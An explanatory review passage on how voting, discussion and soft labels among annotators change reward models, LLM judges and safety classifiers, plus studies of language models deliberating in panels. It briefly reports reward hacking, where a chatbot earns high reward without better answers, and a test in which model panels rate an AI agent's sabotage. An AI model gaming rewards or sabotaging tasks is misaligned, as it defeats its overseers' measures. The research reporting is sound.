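The voting studies can't show what would happen if these annotators talked before the project settled the label, so what follows is inference from the experiments on juries, small groups and annotators.

The person with rare knowledge has the most to gain from discussion. The British annotator can explain that the word means a cigarette, and the other two can look it up in a few seconds. In the earlier experiments, one person who could prove their answer often changed the group's mind. But this works only if the British annotator realises that the others don't know the slang.

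An annotator with an unusual threshold has much less evidence to offer. Someone who finds the flower compliment sexist can explain that it treats women as delicate, but the other two can accept that description and still think the post is harmless, and no one can look up a fact that would settle it. Groups usually side with their majority on such questions, so this annotator would probably lose the discussion as well as the vote, and no record of the dissent would remain unless the project had saved the initial labels.

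Annotators from a targeted group would probably have mixed success in persuading the others. A Muslim annotator can correct a factual mistake about why women wear the hijab, but can't prove to two strangers that a post feels threatening. Whether the others listen may also depend on who is speaking, as the experiments with angry holdouts suggest. Muhumuza and colleagues point out that repeated exposure to slurs and threats harms the people they target. Having to defend their reaction to each post could make this harm worse.

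The other two might also defer to the Muslim annotator, whom they expect to know better. That would preserve a judgment that a vote would have discarded, but the project might then treat one person's opinion as the view of all Muslims. Disagreement among annotators in the reclaimed-slur study suggests that a different Muslim annotator could have led the panel to the opposite label.

Annotators with no preference would probably give way first, since they have no reason to argue. If two of three annotators see no difference between two greetings and the third slightly prefers one, the panel can agree on that greeting within seconds. The consensus label would then look like a preference shared by all three.

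Researchers could test some of these predictions using posts on which members and non-members of a group are known to disagree. Each panel would have one member and two non-members. Some panels would vote and others would discuss, and everyone would give a private label before and after. Giving each post to a second panel with a different member would show whether discussion had preserved a view the group broadly shares or only one member's opinion.

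## How do labels settled by consensus change a reward model or judge?

If a vote or a discussion removes a view from the labels, a model trained on them overestimates how widely the winning view is shared. Developers first turn the labels into reward scores, then use the scores to change how a chatbot answers. Both steps follow known formulas, so researchers can calculate what a change in the labels should do. The experiments on real models described below compare voting with other ways of combining separate answers, and annotators did not talk to each other in any of them.

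### From labels to reward scores

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by comparing two at a time. Each answer gets a score, called its reward. The chance that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B is the logistic function of the gap between their rewards:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = reward of A − reward of B

If the rewards are equal, the chance is 50%, and it approaches 100% as A's lead grows. The chance depends only on the gap between the rewards, so adding ten points to both does not change it.

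Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. It does this by reducing a loss, which for each labelled pair is:

loss = −ln P(winner over loser)

The loss is 0.22 if the reward model gave the winner an 80% chance, and 1.61 if it gave the winner a 20% chance. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, calls this logistic regression on reward differences. It adds that the Bradley–Terry model is useful because it gives a simple loss, not because it captures every reason people's preferences vary.

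Suppose a project has thousands of similar pairs about household chemicals. Answer A lists dangerous mixtures and names the gas each one produces, while answer B gives the same warning without naming the gases. One annotator labels each pair, and A wins 60% of the time. If nothing in the text shows which pairs A will win, the reward model can do no better than give every pair the same gap. The average loss is then:

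−0.6 × ln P(A over B) − 0.4 × ln(1 − P(A over B))

The training loss is smallest when P(A over B) is 0.6, the share of labels that A won. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives a reward gap of d = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln(1.5), or about 0.41. Soft labels of 60% on every pair would give the same gap.

Now suppose panels discuss each pair and A wins 80% of the consensus labels. The gap becomes ln(0.8 / 0.2) = ln(4), or about 1.39, which is more than three times as large, even though the answers are the same and the wider population of annotators may still be split 60/40.

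### From reward scores to a chatbot's answers

Developers then train a chatbot to give answers with high rewards. To keep it from changing too much, they usually subtract a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far its probabilities have moved from those of the starting model:

objective = average reward − β × KL divergence

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. If A and B are the only possible answers, let p₀ be the starting model's chance of giving A and p the trained chatbot's chance. At the best value of p, a further small increase would gain exactly as much reward as it cost in penalty:

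d = β × [ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀))]

The two logarithms contain the new and old odds of A over B, so this rearranges to:

new odds = old odds × e^(d/β)

When β is 0.5, the exponent is twice the gap, so a gap of ln(1.5) multiplies the odds by 1.5² = 2.25, and a gap of ln(4) multiplies them by 4² = 16. The table shows these results alongside those for two other ways of settling the labels.

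| How the project settles each label | Share of labels A wins | Reward gap | Odds of A multiplied by | Chance of A, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator per pair | 60% | 0.41 | 2.25 | 69% |
| Majority vote of three | 64.8% | 0.61 | 3.4 | 77% |
| Discussion, with a mock-jury advantage for A | 71.8% | 0.93 | 6.5 | 87% |
| Discussion that gives A 80% of labels | 80% | 1.39 | 16 | 94% |

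In the third row, supporters of A have the same advantage as mock jurors who argued for acquittal, so a lone supporter persuades the other two 30.5% of the time and a pair persuades the third 95.8% of the time. That still isn't enough to reach 80%, which would require a lone supporter of A on a panel of three to win at least 53% of the time. This could happen if annotators followed a guideline to choose the more informative answer when in doubt, but not just because panels sided with their majority.

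The calculation assumes unlimited data, a reward model that fits the labels exactly and training that continues until the objective can't improve. Real training usually stops sooner, and other kinds of pairs also influence the rewards, so the numbers are only a guide. They also depend heavily on the penalty. With β at 0.1, the 60/40 labels would multiply the odds by about 58, and the 80/20 labels by about a million.

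Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show that this can happen even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. If 51% of people prefer one answer and developers use no penalty, the chatbot scores highest by giving that answer every time, an extreme case that Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse. A penalty helps, but it also carries over any bias in the starting model. With β at 1 and a starting model that gave A half the time, the chatbot would give A 60% of the time, matching the 60/40 labels. If the starting model already favoured A by nine to one, the chatbot would give A 93% of the time.

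They propose a different penalty, under which the best strategy is to give each answer as often as the reward model predicts people would choose it. In tests on two language models, this reduced a measure of the mismatch by 29% and 41%. But the penalty matches the chatbot to the reward model rather than to the annotators, so if discussion had already turned a 60/40 split into 80/20, a perfect match would still be 80/20.

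### When annotators want different things

A reward model's input usually includes the question and the answers but not who labelled them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects annotators' choices but isn't in that input, such as an annotator's income or the standard they were applying.

Training on pooled comparisons provably ranks answers by the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average probability of beating each of the alternatives. The proof assumes that data is unlimited and that every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared.

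Discussion can therefore change which answer gets the highest reward, as well as the size of the gap. Suppose the chatbot could also refuse the question about household chemicals. Sixty percent of the annotators rank the full answer first, the short warning second and the refusal last. The other 40% object to naming the gases, so they rank the short warning first, the refusal second and the full answer last.

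| Answer | Average share won, separate labels | Average share won, if discussion gives the full answer 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 60% | 80% |
| Short warning | 70% | 60% |
| Refusal | 20% | 10% |

With separate labels, the short warning gets the highest reward because nobody ranks it last. The full answer gets the highest reward once it wins more than two-thirds of its comparisons, which happens if discussion raises its share against each alternative from 60% to 80%. The chatbot then learns to give the answer that 40% of annotators like least.

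Pooled comparisons also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college, and most of its users come from high-income families. The majority would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. If 80% of users lose one point of benefit from reading about the grant and 20% gain ten, mentioning it helps by 1.2 points on average. But it loses 80% of comparisons, so the reward model scores mentioning the grant 1.39 lower than leaving it out.

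Discussion might help here, because a low-income annotator could explain that the grant decides whether some students can afford college, and the others might agree that this justifies a small inconvenience. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no training method can always recover this information from comparisons alone. But they warn that giving more weight to strong preferences isn't always safe, because the people with the most extreme preferences may want something dangerous.

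Annotators may also have followed different instructions. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset in which annotators labelled half the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often each model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. This happened 52.4% of the time after training on the helpfulness labels, 3.7% after the harmlessness labels and 25.1% after both. But the model trained only on harmlessness labels did no better than chance at judging ordinary helpfulness.

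A panel that discusses an item can at least agree on which standard to use for it. But if one panel chooses helpfulness and another chooses harmlessness, the pooled labels will still contain the conflict between those standards, without showing any disagreement.

### Clear winners on disputed pairs

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied how reward models handle real disagreements, using two datasets that kept each annotator's answers, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Annotators preferred opposite answers on about 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs where every preference was slight.

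In the samples the researchers examined, annotators often disagreed over how long an answer should be, how to format it or what a vague question meant. Most of the disagreements didn't look like mistakes. Errors in the chatbots' answers played a part in 14% of the MultiPref sample and 24% of the HelpSteer2 sample. These percentages are approximate because the three researchers who labelled the causes agreed only moderately, with kappas just under 0.6.

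They then trained reward models on majority labels and on all the annotators' separate labels. Ideally, a reward model would score two answers far apart when annotators agree on which is better and close together when they don't. One model, trained on combined HelpSteer2 scores, gave an average gap of 1.57 when annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 when most of them called the pair a tie. When annotators strongly preferred opposite answers, the average gap was 1.34, closer to the gap for agreement than to the gap for ties.

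Zhang and colleagues tested whether a small gap between the rewards for two answers could identify pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed. On the MultiPref dataset, the Bradley–Terry model scored 0.458 with majority labels and 0.438 with separate ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so keeping the separate labels didn't help. One reason may be that the gap can be small both when everyone finds the two answers equally good and when each answer has strong supporters. Models that predict a range of scores for each answer did better, at up to 0.615.

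Training on separate labels makes reward models less confident overall. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) found smaller reward gaps after training on soft labels than on majority labels. The effect on accuracy was mixed. With MultiPref data, the model trained on majority labels was more accurate on one benchmark (75.9% against 71.7%) and less accurate on another (57.1% against 59.3%).

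The difference was clearer when Fang and colleagues used the reward models to train a small chatbot. With the majority-label model, the quality of the chatbot's answers soon fell. The researchers attributed this to reward hacking, in which a chatbot finds ways to earn high rewards without giving better answers. Training with the soft-label model didn't lead to the same rapid decline. But the researchers measured quality with another reward model, so the result depends on how accurate that model's scores were.

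LLM judges also tend to pick winners when people disagree. On MultiPref, the judge that Zhang and colleagues tested chose a winner for 76.0% of pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed, compared with 73.1% of pairs on which they agreed on a winner and 42.6% of pairs that most had called ties. The pattern was weaker on HelpSteer2, where the judge chose a winner for 57.3% of all disputed pairs, 64.6% of pairs with an agreed winner, and 51.9% of ties.

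When annotators disagreed about whether a chatbot should answer a risky request or refuse, the judge favoured the answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. Zhang and colleagues point out that a chatbot would therefore lose these comparisons for following a developer's policy of refusing whenever some users would consider an answer unsafe.

They found examples in WildBench, a benchmark that uses an LLM judge. Among the 50 prompts that their reward model rated most divisive, 21 involved a choice between answering and refusing, and the judge preferred the answer every time. In six cases, a chatbot asked the user to clarify an ambiguous request, and the judge preferred the other response in five of them. These are small numbers from prompts chosen for being divisive, so they don't show how often this affects the benchmark as a whole.

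### Less confidence, but the same mistakes

Muhumuza and colleagues trained one safety classifier on majority labels from HateXplain, the hate-speech dataset described earlier, and another on soft labels. Both were right about 80% of the time on posts with unanimous labels and 58% of the time on disputed ones.

On posts that workers had split between "hate speech" and "offensive", the soft-label classifier scored 60.5% and the majority-label one 59.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But when the soft-label classifier made a mistake on these posts, its average confidence was 64.8%, compared with 71.0% for the majority-label classifier. Lower confidence in wrong answers is useful if a platform sends uncertain cases to a human moderator.

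This is a limited improvement in calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it's right. Muhumuza and colleagues don't report how confident the classifiers were when they labeled these posts correctly, and a classifier that was less confident about everything would also be less confident about its mistakes.

The accuracy figures also measure agreement with the majority label, so if two workers chose "offensive" and one chose "hate speech", a classifier that answered "hate speech" was counted as wrong. On disputed posts, 29% of the majority-label classifier's answers matched a worker in the minority. Muhumuza and colleagues describe the other 70% or so as matching the majority, but the accuracy figure implies that only 58% did, and the remaining 13% presumably matched no worker's label.

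### Several acceptable answers, one winner

A preference label can also discard an answer that nobody objected to. For *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 people in Malaysia judged three chatbot answers to each of 107 questions, marking each answer as acceptable or not rather than choosing a favourite. The question of when Malaysia became independent, for example, has two good answers. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia in its wider form, with Sabah and Sarawak, dates from 1963.

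Three people judged each question. On 85 of the 107 questions, or 79%, at least two of them accepted more than one answer. A project that kept only the most accepted answer would have discarded the others. One set of answers was the most accepted on 14 questions, but a majority of the judges accepted its answers on 73.

The 79% is close to what chance would produce. Participants accepted 625 of 963 answers (65%), and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of questions would have had two or more answers with majority support. Chua and colleagues found written explanations that pointed to different local and cultural perspectives, but the 79% doesn't measure how common these were. They didn't train a reward model, so the study shows what the labels would lose but not how a chatbot would change.

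The Bradley–Terry loss cannot record that the losing answer was acceptable. If a panel always discusses two good answers until it picks the one it likes slightly more, training may push their rewards apart as if the loser were bad. A slight preference shared by every panel would then have the same effect as a strong one.

### Scoring a judge against consensus labels

Developers often test an LLM judge by counting how many of its verdicts match the settled labels. Suppose annotators all agree on 70 of a test's 100 items and split 60/40 on each of the other 30. If the settled label is always the majority's, a judge that always gives the majority's answer scores 100%. A judge that differs only by giving the minority's answer on the 30 disputed items scores 70%, even if the minority are the people the content targets and understand it better.

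An average annotator would score 88%, since they match the majority on all 70 agreed items and on 60% of the rest. The first judge, with its perfect score, therefore appears better than people at the task. But it would agree with a randomly chosen annotator only 88% of the time, so a user who trusted that score would disagree with the judge more often than expected. Muhumuza and colleagues cite Gordon and others, who found that for this reason standard scores overstate how well models do on subjective tasks.

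A judge that reports how sure it is can lose points for being honest. On a 60/40 item, the accurate answer is 60% confidence in the majority's label. Under the same kind of loss that trains reward models, where lower is better, the scores are:

| Judge's confidence in the majority's label | Loss against the consensus label | Average loss against individual annotators |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.51 | 0.67 |
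| 95% | 0.05 | 1.23 |

The overconfident judge scores ten times better against the consensus labels but almost twice as badly against the annotators' initial labels. A developer who chooses between judges using only the consensus labels will pick the overconfident one. If the project deleted the initial labels after discussion, nobody can calculate the score against them.

This isn't a problem if the minority was wrong. If the 40% in the minority had overlooked a written rule, a judge that matched them should lose points. But you can't tell from the score whether a judge is repeating a mistake or representing a legitimate view.

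### The case for consensus labels

Labels that people give individually are very noisy. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers, then compared the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in only 68% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% when they had first rated an answer "much" better and 58.6% when they had rated it "slightly" better.

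If each person has a fixed preference and records it correctly with probability a each time, their two answers to the same question will match with probability a² + (1 − a)². When a is 0.8, the answers match with probability 0.68, and one label in five misstates the person's preference. With that many errors, a recorded split of 60/40 could come from a true split of 67/33. The reward gap should then be ln(2), or about 0.69, instead of 0.41.

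So the 60/40 labels in the earlier example may not be accurate. If annotators recorded their true preference only two-thirds of the time, the true split would be 80/20, and a discussion that moved the labels to 80/20 would have corrected the data. But a study of ten people can't show how often annotators typically slip, and they might also correct their slips by looking at each pair again alone.

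Consensus labels can also help a chatbot follow a policy consistently. Suppose the developer's policy clearly requires the full answer to questions about household chemicals. In the earlier calculation, a chatbot trained on the 60/40 labels would break the policy 31% of the time, compared with 6% for one trained on the 80/20 labels. Reducing the minority's influence is a problem in a survey of opinion, but it is what a developer wants when the minority has misapplied a rule. This works only if different panels apply the policy in the same way.

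Agreed labels may be more valuable for testing than for training. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes an experiment in which three people judged which of two chatbot replies was more engaging. The researchers trained reward models on unanimous pairs only, on all the labels including conflicting ones, or on one randomly chosen label per pair. The models trained on conflicting or random labels still did well on unanimous test pairs, probably because errors in different directions cancel out over a large dataset. But when the test used one random label per pair, trained models looked hardly any better than untrained ones.

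That supports using several annotators for a test set, but it doesn't show that they should discuss their answers, because the unanimous labels came from people working separately. A test set made only of unanimous pairs also can't show how a model handles disputed ones.

### Training the same model on different labels

The most direct evidence comes from Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate chatbot answers to prompts related to gender, then combined the toxicity ratings in five ways. They trained seven language models on each version of the data, using a method that learns from preferences without a separate reward model. Another language model scored the toxicity of the trained models' answers from 0 to 1.

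| Training data | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| All ratings, kept separate | −0.242 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One person's rating | −0.146 |
| Only items with unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information. The comparison at the bottom of the table is weak evidence for this because people disagreed on about 85% of items, so the unanimous version had far less data. The version with all ratings also had about three times as many ratings as items.

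The comparison between averages and majority votes is more informative, since both methods give one rating per item. Averaging reduced toxicity by about 45% more. But majority voting suits this dataset badly, because with about three people rating each item on a five-point scale, there was often no majority, and Ali and colleagues broke ties at random. This may be why majority voting did little better than using one person's rating. Lower toxicity also doesn't show that a model represents annotators accurately, since it could reduce its score by avoiding subjects that some of them wanted it to discuss.

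Their "full consensus" data came from people who agreed without discussion. There seems to be no published experiment that trains the same model on labels from before and after a discussion. Any claim about how discussion affects reward models is therefore a prediction, based on how discussion changes labels and how different labels affect training.

To test how consensus labels change a reward model, researchers could run a few hundred panels and collect private labels before and after each discussion, as well as the consensus label. They would train one copy of the model on each set of labels, and another on labels from annotators who had reviewed their own labels without discussion. All the copies would need the same items and the same number of labels. They could then test the copies on items with known answers, to see whether discussion had removed mistakes, and on labels from new annotators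 working alone, to see whether it had exaggerated the majority's view.

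## What happens when language models do the deliberating?

Human panels are slow and expensive, so some researchers have language models discuss disputed answers instead. Others use models to help people deliberate, by drafting a statement a divided group might accept or by summarising what thousands of people wrote.

### People and models judging the same debates

Carro, Mester and colleagues gave people and models much the same test in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten developments in science and technology, with one true and one false statement in each pair. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it funded exploratory research and then lost interest. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated over three rounds,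 each arguing for one statement. The judges chose a statement before reading the debate and again afterwards, and some then discussed it with other judges.

The study used answers from 507 people in five experiments. In one, 127 people read a debate alone and then met in chat rooms of two to four for 3 to 10 minutes, with a coordinator who encouraged everyone to contribute. They didn't have to agree. After reading the debate, 63.0% chose the true statement, and after the discussion 62.2% did, because seven people switched away from the right answer and six switched to it. Average confidence still rose from 66 to 71 out of 100, much as it did when annotators talked to the questioning language model in 2025.

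So few people changed their answers that the experiment could have missed a gain of up to about five percentage points. The discussion may also have added little because everyone in a room had just read the same arguments for both sides.

Carro and colleagues then estimated how often voting would have been right. They took the answers people gave after reading a debate but before any discussion, and divided them into 72 groups of three, with each group's answers coming from people who had read the same debate. A majority vote was right in 45 groups (62.5%). Weighting each vote by the voter's stated confidence gave the right answer in 47 (65.3%).

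Voting therefore scored higher than discussion, but the comparison is indirect. The 62.2% is the share of individuals who were right, while the 65.3% is the share of groups. Combining three answers helps even if nobody learns anything. In the three experiments that supplied the votes, 58.6% of people were right after reading the debate. If their mistakes were independent, a majority of three would be right 62.8% of the time, close to what the majority vote achieved. A fairer test would count the votes within each chat room before and after the discussion.

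Weighting votes by confidence makes sense here because confident people were right more often. Answers given with a confidence of at least 85 were correct 75.0% of the time, compared with 61.3% for all answers. But discussion raised confidence without raising accuracy, so a project that weights votes this way should probably use the confidence people reported before they talked.

In another experiment, 105 people each discussed a debate with two language models that argued for opposite statements. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a net gain of three people, which could easily be chance.

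### Panels of models with planted beliefs

The model judges needed different treatment because they already answered most questions correctly. Claude Sonnet 4 was right about 85% of the time before reading any debate. To create disagreement, Carro and colleagues assigned beliefs in the judges' instructions. For example, they told some judges that humans had developed supersonic aircraft and others that humans hadn't, and asked each judge to respond "authentically from this perspective". In the single-judge tests, Claude Sonnet 4 was right about 91% of the time when assigned a true belief and about 13% when assigned a false one.

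On each panel of three, two judges held one belief and the third held the other. The majority held the true belief on half of the panels, so average accuracy was close to 50% by design.

| Judges | Right before discussion | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model, agreement required | 49.0% | 44.0% |
| Three copies of one model, agreement not required | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| Seven copies of one model, agreement not required | 50.9% | 48.1% |
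| Three judges from a mix of models, agreement not required | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| Seven judges from a mix of models, agreement not required | 58.3% | 64.3% |

The first row counts panel decisions and the others count individual judges' answers. After correction for multiple tests, only the changes in the first and last rows were statistically significant.

Requiring agreement left 19 fewer of the 386 panels with a right answer, even after counting the five that gained one. Some of that drop may come from deadlock rather than from members persuading each other of a wrong answer, because Carro and colleagues counted panels that failed to agree as wrong. There were about 16 such panels, and it isn't clear how many of them had started with a correct majority.

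Majority voting by three copies of the same model reached 53.8%, almost ten points above forced consensus. But the two methods were run separately, and about half of the gap existed before discussion began in the consensus panels.

When the panel had to agree, 53.8% of judges in the minority switched sides, compared with 5.1% of judges in the majority. When agreement was optional, 25.1% and 8.2% did. The first two figures are hard to reconcile with a failure rate of only about 4%, because most panels started divided and nearly half of the minority judges kept their answer. A recorded "consensus" therefore can't always have meant that all three judges gave the same answer.

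On panels made up of copies of the same model, minority judges changed their answers more often when they were right than when they were wrong. With three judges who didn't have to agree, 25.8% of minority judges with a true belief gave up the right answer, while 17.7% of those with a false belief adopted it. The pattern reversed on mixed panels, although the difference between the two kinds of panel was statistically clear only with seven judges. False arguments may have been more persuasive among copies, or the judges may have held more firmly to false beliefs they had been instructed to hold.

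Planting beliefs in the judges also limits what we can learn about labelling from these results. A judge may hold out because it is following its instructions, or switch because it is falling back on what it learned in training. The instructions themselves conflicted, telling judges to keep to their assigned perspective but to revise it if the arguments were strong enough. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that they may have partly measured how models handle this conflict. The study provides better evidence that model judges tend to side with a majority than it does about how often an ordinary panel of models would be wrong.

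The debate had lowered the accuracy of the mixed seven-judge panels from 61.3% to 58.3%, so half of their six-point gain from discussion only recovered that loss. The judges on mixed panels differed in both demographic persona and underlying model, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. The researchers also didn't test voting on mixed panels.

### Replaying a discussion between two experts

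Annotators don't usually argue from planted beliefs, so it would be more useful to test whether models can reproduce a real discussion. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had the records to do this in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*. Two experts in mathematics education had separately labelled what tutors said to students, using 29 categories such as giving a hint or praising a student's effort. They then discussed their disagreements until they reached consensus.

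The researchers took 336 remarks on which the experts had initially disagreed. For each remark, they gave one copy of GPT-4o the first expert's label and another copy the second expert's, then had the copies discuss it for up to ten rounds. The result matched the experts' consensus 52.1% of the time, or 47.6% when each copy was also given a persona based on the expert's doctoral thesis.

If the experts usually settled on one of their two original labels, a coin toss between the two would have matched about half of their decisions. The researchers counted the 38 discussions that never reached a decision as wrong. Without those, the score is slightly higher, with the models matching the experts on about 59% of the other 298 remarks.

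The models may have lacked what the experts had learned from working together, since a label alone doesn't include the reasons or earlier decisions behind it. GPT-4o is also an old model now, and a newer one might do better. The test measures only how well the models predicted the experts' consensus, not how good their labels were.

Starting without the experts' labels worked even worse. GPT-4o labelled 825 remarks twice, once with each persona, and the two sets of labels differed on 110. After discussion, the models matched the experts on only 21.8% of those 110 remarks, and the full set of labels was no more accurate than the better persona's labels had been before discussion.

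Using models to find disputed items worked better than having them settle those items. He and colleagues had six different models label new data, then asked the experts to label 120 remarks the models disagreed on and explain their choices. Another model used these explanations to revise the codebook, the written guidelines for each category. With the revised codebook, the models matched 64.9% of the experts' consensus labels, compared with 57.8% with the codebook the experts had developed over six months. Each expert spent under three hours on the explanations, but they had already spent those months in discussion.

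### How little models differ from each other

A discussion can't bring out a view that nobody on the panel holds. In *The Deliberative Deficit*, Flechtner (2026) measured the range of views in groups of five models on 12 topics that real citizens' assemblies had considered, including climate policy and healthcare. The models rated statements about each topic and ranked possible policies, and Flechtner calculated the average distance between any two members' answers.

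Human assemblies started with an average distance of 18.8, and groups of models with about 6.5. Groups that mixed models from different companies reached only about 9.5. The experiment used a setting that makes a model's answers as repeatable as possible. This probably reduced the differences between copies of the same model, but it can't easily explain why models from different companies were so similar.

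Discussion brought the human participants slightly closer together (from 18.8 to 17.6) and moved the models slightly apart (from 6.5 to 6.8). The models' conversations scored almost as well as the human ones on an automated measure of respect, justification and engagement (2.94 against 2.98 out of 4), so someone who read only the transcripts could easily mistake a narrow discussion for a thorough one.

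If 30% of people would call the cleaning-products answer harmful, a random panel of three would be divided 63% of the time. Three copies of a model that nearly always answers "safe" would hardly ever be divided, and their agreement would give no information about the 30% of people who consider the answer harmful.

The obvious remedy of giving models personas may change their answers less than it seems to. In a study by He and colleagues, agreement was higher between different personas on one model (kappas of about 0.68 to 0.90) than between different models with the same persona (about 0.48 to 0.64). This suggests that the mix of models mattered more than the personas on Carro and colleagues' mixed panels, although those panels did a different task.

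Flechtner tried stronger personas, based on groups of similar answers from real assembly members. These raised the starting distance to 27.7, above the human level. In the assemblies, people's policy rankings had converged more than their views on the underlying considerations. But the models converged on the considerations, while their policy rankings stayed about as far apart as before. This was a pilot with 60 discussions, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere. If it does, a panel of models might come to agree on the reasons for a label without agreeing on the label.

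### Where discussion between models helped

Forecasting is a cleaner test because the answer eventually becomes known and nobody has to plant a belief. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025), groups of three models estimated the chances of 202 events. Each model then read the group's forecasts and reasoning and gave a new estimate. The researchers scored the group's median forecast by log loss, which is also used to train reward models. A lower log loss is better.

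When GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro worked together from the same information, the log loss of their forecasts fell from 0.501 to 0.481, or about 4%. This is equivalent to raising the probability given to the true outcome from 60.6% to 61.8%. It was one of four comparisons, and the improvement would fall just short of statistical significance after correcting for multiple tests. Groups with three copies of one model also got a second look at each question but showed no improvement, so the gain in mixed groups probably came from seeing different forecasts.

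Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) found a more consistent benefit in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*. They adapted the Buenos Aires experiment for three small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The models first answered separately, then tried to agree by exchanging messages of about seven words for up to ten rounds. In most of the tasks, they then answered again alone.

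The models' consensus was more accurate than the average of their first answers on all four tasks, which were counting disks in a jar, rating research papers, detecting sabotage by an AI agent and forecasting the 2026 World Cup. In the World Cup test, combining the groups' answers gave a better forecast for 31 of 44 events than averaging separate answers. The groups did about as well as a betting market, even though the models had no information more recent than July 2025. For the research papers, though, accuracy was measured against the human reviewers' verdict, which is itself a kind of settled label.

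The sabotage task is the closest to safety labelling. The models read records of an AI agent's work and rated from 0 to 10 how suspicious its behaviour was. On 19 of the 25 records that contained sabotage, the combined group ratings were more accurate than the average of separate ratings. On average, neither the separate ratings nor the group ratings flagged any of the 25 harmless records.

Groups of three copies of the same model again gained nothing from discussion on the two tasks where the researchers tried them. Copies tend to make the same mistakes, so they have little to correct in each other.

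These models also had to aim for consensus, so requiring agreement doesn't always make panels less accurate. Most of their answers were numbers, so a group could settle between its members' first estimates. The judges with planted beliefs, however, had to choose between two statements, as annotators do when they label an answer safe or harmful.

On three of the four tasks, one model alone did better than the discussing group. That model was Google's on the jar and World Cup tasks and Anthropic's on the papers task, so a project would need items with known answers to find out which model to trust.

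After the sabotage discussions, 417 of the models' 447 private ratings matched the consensus exactly. These ratings are weaker evidence of persuasion than people's would be, since a model might repeat the agreed number just because it's in the transcript.

### A model that drafts the group's statement

Language models can also help people find common ground without contributing opinions of their own. The best-known example is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Participants write their opinions on a social or political question. One language model drafts group statements, and a reward model predicts how strongly each participant would endorse each one. The participants criticise the chosen draft, and the system revises it.

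In experiments with 5,734 people, participants rated the machine's statements as more informative, clearer and less biased than those written by human mediators. More than 56% preferred the machine's statements, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). Groups were less divided afterwards, but Tessler and colleagues found no such change when people only shared their opinions.

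*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that the machine's first drafts weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their size, but its revised drafts gave the minority more than its share, perhaps because people who disliked a draft had more to write about it. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics* reports that the machine's statements presented the majority position better than human mediators' statements did, but included the minority position about equally well. Readers may therefore not have noticed a difference in how the two treated minority views.

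Critics question whether this process counts as deliberation. Flechtner points out that participants rated statements instead of reasoning with each other, so they may have endorsed wording vague enough for everyone to accept without understanding their opponents any better. Without rejecting the result, Flechtner wants researchers to test whether people's reasons and policy preferences fit together better afterwards. The fall in division suggests that people did more than accept a well-written text, but it doesn't explain why they changed their minds.

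A group statement can also include more detail than a label. For example, it can record that most people think the list of dangerous mixtures is safe, while some would leave out the names of the gases.

### Minority opinions in model summaries

A project with thousands of written reasons might ask a model to summarise them before anyone decides on a policy. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well 18 models did this. The models summarised opinions from people in the United States on two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI had changed their lives, with 1,000 opinions on each. A smaller model, trained on people's ratings of summaries, scored how well each summary represented each person's opinion, from 0 to 1.

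Summaries represented people less well if they thought their opinion was in the minority. The gap was up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. The researchers also used software to find opinions with unusual content, and the average gaps for these were 0.03 and 0.04. When they divided the opinions at random, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002.

The gaps are small and depend on an imperfect scorer, whose ratings correlated at about 0.48 with people's own. They don't necessarily show unfairness, since a short summary that gives each view space in proportion to its support will leave out details of rare ones. Losing those details matters more when a rare opinion contains a fact that nobody else mentioned.

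The two ways of identifying a minority found mostly different people, with less than 10% overlap. Many who felt they were in the minority expressed common views with a lot of uncertainty. People with unusual reasons, such as one person who thought tariffs were good because they restarted conversations about race, often didn't know their reasons were unusual. A labelling project that asked annotators whether their view was unusual would therefore miss many of the reasons a summary is likely to leave out.

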